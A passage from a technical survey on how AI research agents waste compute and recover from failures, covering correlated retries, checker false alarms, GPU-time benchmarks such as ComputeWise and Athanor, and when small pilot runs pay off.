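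A failure is therefore evidence that the step is hard. The first attempt has a 50% chance of success, but the chance falls to 18% after one failure and 11% after two, because most of the steps still unsolved by then are hard. An untried approach with a 50% chance is a far better use of the next training run than a third try at the old one.

The usual measure of this effect is the intraclass correlation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between repeated runs of the same task. In the example, the success probabilities have a variance of 0.16 and a single pass-or-fail outcome has a variance of 0.25, so the intraclass correlation is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) applies the measure to coding agents, where a value near 1 means that attempts at the same issue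 mostly end the same way.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a quick check for hidden correlation between attempts, which is to run every task k times and compare the share of tasks that succeeded all k times with the average success rate raised to the power k. The two agree when attempts are independent. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) quotes a result for OpenAI's GPT-4o on simulated retail-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. The model succeeded on 61% of tasks in a single attempt and on 25% in all eight attempts. Independent attempts with a 61% success rate would have succeeded all eight times on about 2% of tasks.

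*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, includes an extreme case. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved each task on either all three attempts or none, so retrying gained nothing.

First-attempt accuracy is a poor guide to how much retries will help. Liu, Wang and colleagues gave language models 32 attempts at each of 50 arithmetic problems per difficulty level. Their smallest model solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts, but it never solved a base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits. A larger model went from 14% to 84% on six-digit multiplications. If each attempt had an independent 14% chance of success, it would have reached 99%. The 14% is based on only seven correct answers out of 50, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

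Agents that build machine-learning models repeat their failures too. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) describes one agent in a Kaggle competition on predicting rainfall. Its first program passed an outdated setting to LightGBM, a library for decision-tree models, which raised an error that the agent's own code caught and hid. The agent then wrote nearly the same program 72 more times, and only two of its 74 attempts were valid. With an added component that recorded the error and banned the faulty pattern, 31 of 39 attempts were valid. This is one competition with one seed, and probably a striking case, but it shows that an agent can make dozens of attempts and test almost nothing.

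*ML-AutoResearch* (2026) sorted the final failures of several research agents by type. The untrained baseline models mostly got stuck in editing loops, repeatedly applying changes that didn't work until they used up their allowance. Frontier models avoided the loops but often ended with a score below the baseline, a failure an agent can usually see only after using the compute for training. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), in which agents try to reproduce past improvements to the nanoGPT speedrun, found that most first proposals crashed. Searches that revised earlier attempts had a smaller share of crashes than searches that only made new proposals, except with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose crashes gradually outnumbered its working programs. All of these models were from mid-2025 or earlier.

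A failed attempt can also make the next one more likely to fail, if the agent keeps the failed reasoning in the text the model reads before each step. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models this with a higher error rate on retries than on first attempts. If the chance of success, p, falls from 0.7 on the first attempt to 0.5 on the others, at least one of three attempts succeeds 92.5% of the time, compared with 97.3% at a constant 0.7. The paper also gives a formula for dividing a fixed budget between pipeline length and number of attempts, but its proof has the wrong sign for a second derivative, so the split it presents as the best is the worst under its own approximation.

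Correlation between the steps of a project raises the chance of finishing it, while correlation between attempts lowers it. If some sessions go well throughout and others go badly throughout, the failures cluster in the bad sessions, and the chance that every step succeeds is higher than pⁿ. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) covers this effect for chains of agent actions. In the limiting case, where four steps with a 70% success rate all succeed or fail together, the project succeeds 70% of the time, compared with 24% if the steps are independent.

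The chance of success per attempt, p, is hard to estimate. Using one average for many different tasks overstates the value of retries, as the example with easy and hard steps showed. Estimating p separately for each task from a few trial runs understates it, according to *The Retry Tax* (2026). Suppose a task has a true p of 0.5 and the agent estimates it from a single run. The estimate is either 0 or 1, so the predicted chance of success within three attempts is also 0 or 1, and averages 0.5. The true chance is 0.875. The paper adds that modeling an agent that learns from each failure requires tracking the attempts in order, as in the previous section's calculation for informed retries.

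### Checkers and repairs make mistakes too

The detection probability accounts for failures that the agent misses. A checker can also reject good work, and a repair can break something that was fine. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, adds both to the multiplicative model with four rates. The catch rate c is the chance that the checker flags a real error, and the fix rate r is the chance that the agent then repairs it. The false-alarm rate f is the chance that the checker flags a correct step, and the breakage rate b is the chance that the needless repair damages it. A step that succeeded with probability p now succeeds with probability

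p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr.

The checker helps only if (1 − p)cr is larger than pfb. On a step with p = 0.7, a fairly good checker with c = 0.8, r = 0.7, f = 0.1 and b = 0.3 rescues 16.8% of all attempts and ruins 2.1%. On a step with p = 0.95, the same checker rescues 2.8% and ruins 2.85%, so the agent would do slightly better without it. A checker that helps a weak agent may need a much lower false-alarm rate to help a strong one.

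Dastidar measured three of these rates for a product of his company, Leni, on 397 spreadsheet tasks. The system recalculated each finished spreadsheet, and a small model checked the values against the instructions. Of the 40 spreadsheets with errors, the checker flagged eight (c = 0.20), and the agent repaired six of those (r = 0.75). The checker flagged none of the 357 correct spreadsheets, so f was close to zero. The repairs added 1.5 points to the final score. In a single further run, the model that had written the spreadsheets checked its own work, and the number of repairs fell to two.

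This is a vendor's test of its own system, and a spreadsheet task has an exact right answer, which most experiments don't. The low catch rate is still a useful warning. If an agent detected only 20% of its failures on a training step with p = 0.7, it would succeed 74% of the time even if it could pay for unlimited retries, compared with 70% for a single run.

False alarms do more harm when the agent reruns a rejected experiment from the start. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and the check rejects a bad attempt with probability d and a good one with probability f. The chance of rejecting an attempt is then x = (1 − p)d + pf, and the step succeeds within k attempts with probability p(1 − f)(1 − x^k)/(1 − x). With p = 0.7, d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, unlimited attempts give 0.91, compared with 0.92 without false alarms. If the agent has only one attempt and discards whatever it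 rejects, false alarms reduce success from 0.70 to 0.63. False alarms from a unit test do little harm, but each one on an eight-hour run wastes $36.

### Decay and recovery in long tasks

Most measurements of how agents fail and recover come from coding, office work and question answering. They don't give values of p or d for a training run, but they do test whether the model has the right form.

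Khanal and colleagues ran ten open-weight models three times each on 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing. The average success rate on a single attempt was 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes, 59.8% on tasks of up to half an hour, 50.5% on tasks of up to two hours and 52.1% on longer ones. They argue that success falls faster than pⁿ, the rate expected if an agent completed each of n steps independently with probability p, because an agent that has made one error tends to persist in it. Qwen3 30B, one of their examples, solved 75.8% of the short tasks. If a long task counts as four short ones, the model would solve 33% of the long tasks at the pⁿ rate, but it solved 22.2%.

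Eight of the ten models solved more long tasks than the fourth power of their short-task rate predicts. Mistral 24B, for instance, solved 62.6%, against a prediction of about 30%. The exponent of four is a guess, and the kind of work matters more than its length. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average share of subtasks completed, weighted by importance, fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in coding but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

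In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 1,050 simulated business tasks of increasing size. On average, agents completed 90.4% of a task's goals on the smallest tasks and 46.8% on the largest. When goals failed a check on the smallest tasks, agents fixed 84.4% of them within three further checks and 87.9% within seven. On the largest tasks, they fixed 69.6% within three and 73.0% within seven.

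If checks were independent and each had the same chance of success, the 84.4% success rate after three checks would rise to about 99% after seven, and the 69.6% rate to about 94%. In both cases, the four extra checks added less than four points, as expected if the agent cannot fix some failures. The agents also did not always use all their tries. On the largest tasks, 54% of failed final answers came from runs that had completed less than a quarter of the goals and still had more than half of their tool calls left. The two Opus agents that ended their research projects with most of their token budget unused behaved similarly.

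Noticing a failure doesn't guarantee a useful retry either. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems working on questions and programming tasks. The fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the end, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the mistaken belief or plan behind it. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would have made the same mistake again. No person checked the full set of annotations, but in 59% of the runs that also had human labels, the model placed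 the start of the error within one step of where the labellers had.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on detection. Human annotators marked the first mistake in 2,518 agent runs on software repair, terminal tasks and biological data analysis. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. If an agent on the four-step project also missed 38.5% of its failures and detected the other 61.5%, unlimited retries would bring its probability of finishing to 0.54. This comparison is loose because an agent may notice a mistake too late to fix it.

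Errors also spread from step to step. In software repair, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. These steps are single actions, so a coding or training step in the four-step project would contain many of them. A run of bad actions therefore looks more like one failure than many independent ones.

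Whether agents recovered from a mistake depended mainly on the feedback they got from the environment. In software repair, agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. In terminal tasks, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks, because they had less feedback to confirm a repair. A training script that crashes provides feedback similar to that in software repair, but a silent bug does not.

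The biological tasks are the closest of the three to research, and there the agents missed their mistakes and failed to fix them. Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model, Scout, to recognise good runs, and used it to choose one of 16 attempts at each biological task. Success rose from 50.1% to 53.2%. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, a perfect checker choosing among 16 would have solved practically every task. Either the attempts often failed on the same tasks, or Scout, which had no biological tasks in its training data, often failed to identify the successful ones, or both.

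## How much of the GPU time that agents use does the answer need?

An agent can waste part of its experiment budget even when none of its runs fail. It may launch runs that cannot change its conclusion, or hold idle GPUs while it thinks or waits. Both leave fewer GPU-hours for retries. ComputeWise, the benchmark that contains the nine-optimizer task, measures both kinds of waste. Pakhomov and colleagues built it because earlier benchmarks scored only the agent's result, and because the usual measure of efficiency, the share of time that GPUs are busy, counts useless work as efficient.

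### Known answers on simulated GPUs

One agent session can occupy four GPUs for most of a day, so running hundreds of sessions on real hardware would be very expensive. The simulated GPU avoids that expense by replaying recorded runs. When an agent launches one of a task's scripts, the script starts normally, and a modified version of PyTorch finds the matching recording. The script then waits as long as the original run took and returns the original losses or scores, so an eight-hour job still takes eight hours but needs no GPU. If the agent has edited the script so that no recording matches, the work runs on a CPU or the simulator rejects it.

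The recordings fix the right answer to each task in advance, so the researchers can compare agents on time alone. The time ratio is the time an agent takes to reach a correct, supported answer, divided by the time a careful schedule takes for the same task on the same GPUs. "Supported" means that the agent ran the experiments on which the answer rests, so a lucky guess doesn't count. The agent's time includes its thinking, because reserved GPUs cost the same whether they are busy or idle.

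Eight of the nine tasks provide four simulated H100s, and the other provides eight. Three tasks ask for a complete table of results, so every job is needed. The other six ask for a decision under a stated rule, and early results can make some of the remaining jobs unnecessary. Four tasks use recorded evaluations of methods for storing a language model's key-value cache, its working memory of the text it has read so far. The other five use recorded training runs.

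The table shows how much work is available in each task, how much of it the careful schedule runs, and how unaided agents divided the GPU time they held.

| Task | GPU-hours on offer | GPU-hours needed | Needed work | Unneeded work | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose among nine optimizers | 70.6 | 15.4 | 22% | 69% | 9% |
| Choose among five optimizers, A | 27.8 | 20.8 | 66% | 20% | 15% |
| Choose among five optimizers, B | 27.8 | 20.8 | 67% | 20% | 13% |
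| Find the best of three optimizers at 95% confidence | 31.6 | 15.3 | 42% | 40% | 17% |
| Choose among seven data filters | 10.8 | 6.2 | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Find cache methods that keep the model's score | 36.1 | 9.0 | 23% | 38% | 39% |
| Table of cache results, jobs listed | 36.1 | 36.1 | 71% | 1% | 28% |
| Table of cache results, jobs not listed | 36.1 | 36.1 | 71% | 2% | 28% |
| Table of 38 evaluations on eight GPUs | 53.3 | 53.3 | 53% | 1% | 46% |

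### Nineteen hours for a four-hour answer

In the nine-optimizer task, the training log is enough to rule out eight of the nine candidates within the first half hour of their first runs. A careful engineer would stop those eight runs there and finish only the ten runs that still matter. This takes 15.4 GPU-hours, or 4.0 hours on four GPUs. Claude Opus 5.5 instead trained all 50 runs to the end, which gave the right answer but took 19.0 hours.

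The GPUs were busy 93% of that time, so a utilisation monitor would have made the session look efficient. This session, which had $2 of tokens and $520 of GPU time in the earlier cost comparison, held 76 GPU-hours. The careful schedule holds 16, or $110. The 60 extra GPU-hours are enough for about 42 more training runs of average length, which could test another eight optimizers with five runs each.

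An engineer may not want to reject an optimizer on a single run. Pakhomov and colleagues calculated that an agent could give every candidate all five runs, stop each run at the log line that settles its result, and still finish in 6.5 hours. Most of the 15 extra hours therefore came from letting runs continue after their results were clear.

Other models did much the same. In nine of 12 sessions without help, the agent completed all 50 runs, and across the 12 sessions, 68% of the GPU time went to candidates that their own results had already ruled out. GPT-6 Astra's fastest session kept the GPUs 98% busy and took 18.1 hours. The files ask for five runs per optimizer, and a researcher might want the complete results for another purpose, so the extra work is unneeded only for the decision in the brief. The careful schedule also has an advantage because it relies on knowing in advance which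 candidate will pass. Without that knowledge, the agents' time ratios on this task would be about 9% lower.

### Idle GPUs and busy GPUs

Across 148 sessions on all nine tasks, eight models without help spent 52% of their GPU time on needed work and 22% on unneeded work, and left the GPUs idle for the other 26%. In the 125 sessions that ended with a supported answer, the median time ratio was 1.44. Of those sessions, 32 took at least twice as long as the careful schedule, and nine took more than four times as long. Busy GPUs were a poor sign of efficiency, since 16 of the 24 sessions that kept them at least 90% busy took at least 1.25 times as long as the careful schedule.

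GPUs sat idle mainly at the end of a session, when three had run out of work and the fourth was still running a long job. Only about 5% of GPU time was lost because agents overlooked a job that was ready to run. The table of cache results has 40 evaluations that take 36.1 GPU-hours in total, so four GPUs need at least nine hours. One evaluation takes 8.1 hours and has to start within the first hour for the table to be finished in nine. The brief lists it 36th, and agents mostly launched jobs in list order. An agent that starts it after four hours can't finish before 12.1 hours, a third later than necessary.

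Small engineering choices also affect how long a session takes. Three Opus sessions on the data-filter task ran the same 16 training jobs and reached supported answers, but the fastest took 1.74 hours and the slowest 3.68. In the slowest session, the agent filtered the data with one CPU process per recipe to keep the documents in order, and all four GPUs sat idle for two hours between batches of training runs.

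Human researchers waste GPU time too. Jeon and colleagues (2019), cited by Pakhomov and colleagues, found that successful jobs on a shared company cluster spent 62% of their GPU time after their training loss came within 0.1% of its lowest value. Some of that extra training may have been useful, since a model can keep improving on new data after its training loss levels off.

### Reminders and schedulers

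Pakhomov and colleagues tried two ways to keep agents from leaving GPUs idle. They asked agents in the brief to keep every GPU busy until all the runs had finished. Separately, they gave agents a scheduler, a program that starts submitted jobs in order as GPUs become free.

Both the sentence and the scheduler worked on simple lists of jobs. Given 14 jobs of 6 to 27 minutes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 divided them among the four GPUs in advance, and some GPUs ran out of work while jobs were still queued on another. Its median time was 1.45 times that of the best schedule, and fell to 1.02 times with the sentence and 1.08 times with the scheduler.

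Neither fix removed the waste on the nine research tasks. The researchers compared 62 sessions without help, 55 with the sentence and 54 with the scheduler, all by Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The share of GPU time left idle when a job could have started fell from 5.9% to 0.5% with the sentence and 2.6% with the scheduler. But idle time with nothing left to launch stayed at about 22%, and unneeded work rose from 21.3% to 26.3% with the sentence and 24.6% with the scheduler.

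Unneeded work rose because an agent can keep a GPU busy by launching more runs, whether or not the answer needs them. On the nine-optimizer task, the agent launched fewer than 50 runs in three of six sessions without help, but 49 or 50 in all 12 sessions with either the sentence or the scheduler. In the tables of cache results, the long evaluation started after 4.0 hours without help, 5.6 with the sentence, and 5.4 with the scheduler. The scheduler starts jobs in the order the agent submits them, so it doesn't help if the agent puts the longest job near the end. Haiku's time ratio on the eight-GPU table did improve, from 2.13 to 1.26 with either fix, because it started the longest job about three hours earlier.

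Repeated reminders to use hardware more efficiently can worsen an agent's results. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, gave an agent built on the open-weight model GLM 5.2 one A100 GPU and 12 hours for each of 14 MLE-bench competitions. Whenever CPU or GPU use fell below 50%, the harness sent the agent a reminder, at most once every five minutes. With these reminders, the agent's average rank fell from the 58.8th percentile of human entrants to the 51.1st, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 13.9 points for the drop. Its medal rate also fell, from 40% to 30%, but that difference could be noise.

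The best solution the agent produced in each session was worse too, so poor selection among its candidates does not alone explain the worse result. The messages may have distracted the agent, as Brilliantov and colleagues suggest happened in a separate test, where four scheduled messages about elapsed time lowered the rank by 5.5 points. The trigger was also crude, since a training run that fills the GPU but needs little CPU would set it off.

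Brilliantov and colleagues found that removing the agent's tools for running jobs in the background made no significant difference, much as ResearchGym's parallel-job tool had not helped its agent. When they also removed a tool that reported hardware use and remaining time, the medal rate fell from 59% to 51%, so being able to look up this information on demand appeared to help.

### A plan that gives each job a purpose

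Pakhomov and colleagues' own harness has the agent write a plan before launching anything. The plan lists every job the decision could require, with an estimated length for each. The agent marks as checks the results that could rule out a candidate with the least GPU time, and the candidate's other jobs wait until those checks have passed. A program then launches the jobs, starting with long ones and checks that other work depends on. When a result arrives, the program shows it to an agent beside the number it has to beat. If the agent rejects the candidate, the program cancels that candidate's remaining jobs.

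In one session, Sonnet had to find which cache methods score within two points of the uncompressed model on every workload. It chose two short evaluations to check each method. Half an hour in, one method scored 59.96, while the uncompressed model scored 62.42. A helper agent rejected the method seven seconds later, and the program stopped one running evaluation and removed two from the queue, including one that takes 8.1 hours. Six methods failed this way within about half an hour. The session took 4.5 hours, compared with 9.7 hours for an earlier one without help.

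The researchers summarised the gains by taking the median time ratio for each pair of a model and a task and adding up the excess over 1. Across five models and 39 pairs, this total fell 82%, from 31.3 to 5.6. The reduction was about 90% for the three Claude models, 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and 48% for GPT-6.1 Sol, which they tested on only four tasks. A Claude session cost at most about $15 in tokens and usually freed between 1.2 and 57 GPU-hours, worth $8 to $394. Astra's sessions cost between $18 and $183 in tokens, which could cancel out much of the saving on a short task.

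The harness failed mostly on two judgements the agent makes in its plan. One is when to stop repeating an experiment. The task with three optimizers allows up to 49 training runs, and the careful schedule tests the results at fixed points and stops after 24. The program ends the runs early only if the plan includes such interim tests. Of the 48 plans, 27 included them, and none of those were Haiku's. In 17 of the other sessions, the agent ran all 49 and took just over twice as long as the careful schedule. Fixing the sample size in advance is statistically sound, so these agents were cautious rather than wrong.

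Agents also have to judge which job will take longest. On the eight-GPU table, one 8.1-hour evaluation sets the finishing time. Every plan underestimated its length relative to the other jobs, by a factor of between 1.4 and 12, and in 45 of 47 sessions the program did not start it in the first batch. Better estimates would have fixed only part of this. When the researchers put the true length into each plan and recomputed the schedule, the program still delayed the job in 26 of the 47 cases, 21 of them because of how the program itself predicts lengths.

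### Limits of the benchmark

The researchers chose tasks on which agents kept wasting GPU time, so the 52% figure does not estimate how much agents waste in general. Of 28 realistic task designs, they dropped 12 because agents wasted too little time on them, two because the sentence about busy GPUs fixed the problem, four because agents did not reach supported answers, and one because it duplicated another task. This selection also makes the two simple fixes look weaker than they would on an ordinary mix of research jobs. The harness's results are biased in the opposite direction, because the researchers adjusted it on the same nine tasks they used to test it.

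No agent ran on physical GPUs. Pakhomov and colleagues reran 194 jobs on real H200s to check the recordings, and all the decisions that depended on training speed matched. One cache decision matched only with the version of PyTorch used for the original recordings. The simulator slowed jobs too much when they shared a GPU. Two small evaluations sharing one real GPU each kept 82–89% of their normal speed, but the simulator gave them 50%. With realistic sharing, the median ratio on the table of cache results with no job list fell from 1.29 to 1.14 for Astra and from 1.41 to 1.23 for Opus. Both are below 1.25, the threshold for waste that the researchers had set in advance.

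The careful schedules also use each job's known running time, which the agents have to guess or measure, and most medians come from two or three sessions. These problems matter less for the nine-optimizer result because its gap is so large. But all the tasks consist of jobs that someone had already written and run, so they largely leave out crashes and repairs.

### Meeting the same bug again

*Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, which reported the rainfall case where an agent wrote nearly the same faulty program dozens of times, also measured how common such repetition is in an agent called AIDE. AIDE builds a tree of programs, each a new draft or a revision of an earlier one. When a program crashes, AIDE shows the error only to the model call that repairs it, so other branches can hit the same bug. In 90 sessions on nine prediction tasks with tabular data, 46.0% of AIDE's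 programs hit a bug that had already occurred in the same session.

This is a share of programs. The share of compute is probably smaller, because a program that crashes stops early, while a valid one trains to the end. The sessions also ran for two hours on 22 CPU cores, without a GPU, and used GPT-5-mini, a small and inexpensive model. On long GPU runs, the compute wasted by a repeated bug would depend on how late the crash comes.

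The researchers then gave AIDE a shared list of errors and working fixes to read before writing each program, and made it abandon a branch after a timeout. The share of programs that hit a known bug fell to 7.8%. AIDE's first-try fix rate rose from 41% to 72%, and its average number of attempts per bug fell from 6.4 to 1.4. Independent attempts with a 41% chance of success would average about 2.4 per bug, so AIDE's failures clustered heavily without the list. The average of 1.4 with the list matches what independent attempts would give at a 72% success rate.

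Some of the improvement probably came from knowledge that AIDE did not gain during the session. The first program was valid in 69% of sessions with the list and in 3% without it, and a list that starts empty could not have helped with the first program. Still, *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) had already described a case in which AIDE fixed one bug, introduced another, and brought back the first while repairing the second. The experts who found the cycle proposed a list of known bugs as the remedy.

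### A four-day campaign on real GPUs

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of GPU use in open-ended research. Four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, each with eight GPUs, had 104 hours to turn Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model trained only to predict text, into one that follows instructions and solves problems. The model's average score on six tasks rose from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the developer's own instruction-tuned version.

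Athanor runs every job in the background and sends the result to the agent as soon as it arrives, so an agent can run several experiments at once. Jobs held the GPUs for 93% of the available GPU-hours, and GPUs were idle while waiting for an agent for less than 1%. The agents worked for 9% of the time and waited for jobs for 87%. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an earlier campaign in which an agent used about 2,400 GPU-hours over ten weeks. That agent was active for roughly 10% of the time, and the rest went to training or waiting in a queue for GPUs.

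A job can hold a GPU without computing on it. Athanor's GPUs computed for about 75% of the available hours, 18 percentage points less than the share for which jobs held them. During reinforcement learning, each training step had to wait for the model's longest answer, which left 155 GPU-hours almost unused. Jobs and evaluations took about another 90 GPU-hours to start up. Together these delays explain around 40% of the gap. Utilisation also depends on the kind of work. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol kept four GPUs busy most consistently when it trained models on large amounts of text. It used them in short bursts for reinforcement learning, and barely used the one GPU it had when the task was to build a harness.

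Only 26 of the 500 jobs in the Athanor campaign failed, mostly because of errors in the agents' own programs. The GPU time cost about $10,800 at $3.49 an hour, and the agents' tokens cost $1,074.

Zhou and colleagues could not measure unneeded work as ComputeWise does, because nobody knew the best training recipe in advance. The final model descends from 22 of the 174 model versions that the agents evaluated in full, but the agents had to test the others to learn that they were worse. The spending record is more informative. The best score reached about 50 after $1,100 and about 60 after $2,400, while the last six points cost about $8,000. That is about $55 per point up to 60 and about $1,300 per point after that.

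Zhou and colleagues trace the slowdown to the agents' choice of training data in the first hour. All four picked the same public collection of worked-out reasoning as their main source, and none compared it with an alternative under equal conditions. Two later attempts with other data scored lower, and the agents dropped each after one round of experiments. They added no new training data in the last two days, which they spent averaging closely related models and training them on their own answers. The agents may have made the same choice because they were copies of the same language model. One campaign can't show whether a more varied team would have gained more from the last $8,000.

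## Can a small pilot run catch the failure first?

A few pilot runs would have let the Athanor agents compare sources of training data with little compute before they chose one. What a researcher can learn from a pilot depends on whether they reduce the number of examples, the number of training steps, or the size of the model.

### Six pilots, from cheapest to dearest

The smallest pilot runs the whole program on one batch, the group of examples a model processes in a single training step. The agent trains for a step or two, evaluates on a handful of examples, saves the model and loads it again. For an eight-hour job, this takes perhaps a minute. It reveals wrong array shapes and missing files, and a bug in the saving code crashes the program in the first minute instead of the eighth hour. If the agent shortens the training loop but skips evaluation and saving, the pilot won't catch crashes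 in those steps.

One batch also allows a simple test for silent bugs. An untrained language model should spread its predictions almost evenly over its vocabulary, so its first loss should be close to the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size. For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, that is 10.8. A first loss far from this value points to a mistake in the starting weights or the loss calculation. The test can't find problems that appear only in longer or larger runs, such as a slow memory leak. On one GPU, it also can't find bugs that occur only when training is spread over many GPUs.

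The next pilot trains the model on a few dozen examples until it has memorised them. Almost any working model can do this, so a loss that doesn't approach zero means that something in the model, the loss function or the optimizer is broken. The agent can then run its normal evaluation on the same examples. The score should be nearly perfect, and if it isn't, the scoring code is probably wrong. This pilot misses some bugs in the data. If a program shuffles the labels once and pairs them with the wrong inputs, the model memorises the wrong pairs and passes. Passing also doesn't show that an idea is good, because a model built on a bad idea can memorise a few dozen examples too.

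A pilot on a subsample, say 10% of the training data, exposes mismatched labels, because a model trained on them predicts new examples no better than chance. It can also rule out some bad ideas, although a large model may overfit a small sample and score below a smaller model that it would beat on the full data. The test set should stay at full size, because shrinking it saves very little time and makes the measured accuracy noisier. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points on 10,000 test examples and 1.3 points on 1,000.

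Running fewer steps shows whether the loss falls at all and whether a method is too slow. LinkedIn's 30-step test and Karpathy's five-minute runs are both pilots of this kind. Most training programs lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, so a pilot has to compress that schedule into its shorter length. Otherwise it measures only the opening phase. Even then the best settings may differ. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) reports that the best settings for one training length do not carry over unadjusted to another. An agent that picks its learning rate in a short pilot can therefore pick the wrong one for the full run. (Stopping a full run midway is a different technique, and the next section covers it.)

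Shrinking the model saves the most compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data, so halving both cuts it to about a quarter. Some groups have to shrink the model. According to *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026), the GPUs that companies building recommendation systems set aside for experiments often can't hold the full model in memory.

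The pilot that uses the most compute is a series of increasingly large models, which shows whether a method's advantage grows or shrinks with scale. By the same paper's calculation, runs at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of full scale together use about 55% as much compute as one full run.

| Pilot | Crash | Silent bug | Noise | Idea that doesn't work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One batch | Most, if it also evaluates and saves | Wrong starting loss | No | No |
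| Memorise a tiny sample | Most | Broken model, loss or scoring code | No | No |
| Subsample of the data | Most | Also mismatched labels | No | Some |
| Fewer steps | Most | Also a loss that falls too slowly | With repeated seeds | Some, especially slow methods |
| Smaller model | Most, except memory errors at full size | Most that a full run would show | With repeated seeds | Many |
| Series of sizes | Same as above | Same as above | With repeated seeds | Many, including some that fail only at scale |

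A pilot helps with noise only if it takes little enough compute to repeat. The 16 runs needed to detect an improvement of 0.005 in the optimizer task take about 23 GPU-hours at full size and under six at half scale, if the noise and the improvement stay the same size in the smaller model. A pilot with few repeats can give misleading results. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) lists three claims from its own pilot, which had a sample of three. With a sample of 50, the paper retracted one claim and marked another as provisional. One part of the model fell from the top three to 31st place in the ranking of parts most changed by training.

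### When a pilot pays

Suppose a full run uses c units of compute and a share p of the agent's candidates is good. Without pilots, the agent needs 1/p full runs on average to find a good candidate, or c/p units of compute.

A pilot costs a·c, where a is a small fraction. After seeing its result, the agent drops a bad candidate with probability s and a good one with probability f. It pays for a pilot on every candidate, then launches full runs for the good ones that pass, a share p(1 − f), and for the bad ones that pass, a share (1 − p)(1 − s). Only the good ones that pass count as successes. The average cost per success is therefore

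c[a + p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − s)] / [p(1 − f)].

Setting this below c/p and simplifying gives the condition for a pilot to save money:

a < (1 − p)(s − f).

If the agent drops good candidates as often as bad ones, s equals f and the right-hand side is zero, so even a free pilot saves nothing. The table uses p = 0.3 and an eight-hour run at $36.

| Pilot | a | s | f | Cost per success | In dollars |
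|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.3c | $120 |
| Cheap and accurate | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.7c | $61 |
| Accurate but expensive | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.6c | $95 |
| Cheap but misleading | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4.4c | $158 |

The accurate pilot would save money even if it cost 49% as much as a full run. The misleading pilot costs more than using no pilot, and making it cheaper wouldn't help, because the agent discards 40% of its good candidates and keeps 80% of the bad ones.

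Pilots save the most compute when good candidates are rare. Karpathy's agent found an improvement in one of 35 experiments. At that rate, the low-compute, accurate pilot would reduce the compute needed per improvement from 35 full runs to about 10.5. If 90% of candidates are good, as with small, well-understood changes, the pilot has to use less than 7% of the compute of a full run to be worth running.

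Pilots also raise the chance of success within a fixed budget. A budget of $180 covers five eight-hour runs, and at p = 0.3 at least one of them succeeds 83% of the time. Spending the same money on four full runs and 20 of the accurate pilots raises the chance to about 99%.

The formula assumes that the agent has plenty of candidates. If it has only one good idea, it loses that idea with probability f, and the GPU-hours it saved elsewhere don't recover it. The formula also assumes that every failed run uses the full compute c. A bug that crashes the full run in its first minute uses no more compute there than in a pilot, so a one-batch test saves compute mainly on late crashes.

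Pilots can be run in sequence, from smallest to largest, which helps when the smaller test catches failures that the next one would miss. Suppose a one-batch test at 0.2% of the full cost catches the 30% of bad candidates that crash, and the accurate 5% pilot then runs on the rest. If that pilot rejects 80% of the remaining bad candidates, the cost per success falls from 1.7c to 1.5c. If it would have caught all the crashes anyway, the cost stays at about 1.7c.

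### Agents that run their own pilots

The values of s and f for an AI agent have to come from experiments. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) measured something close to them at Meta in *AI Research Preference Models*. They collected 1,000 pairs of candidate programs that earlier agents had written for 40 image, video and audio tasks. For each pair, OpenAI's GPT-5 had to choose the program that would lead to the better test score after further improvement. It could first write and run its own pilots on an H200, a newer chip than the H100. Random guessing would be right half the time.

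The table gives the share of pairs in which GPT-5 chose correctly. The last column is calculated from those shares, assuming that exactly one program in each pair is worth running and that a wrong choice wastes a full run. Under these assumptions, a correct choice takes (pilot time + run time) ÷ accuracy on average.

| Time limit for pilots | Correct choices | Cheaper than the row above if a full run exceeds |
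|---|---|---|
| No pilots, only reading the code | 64.7% | – |
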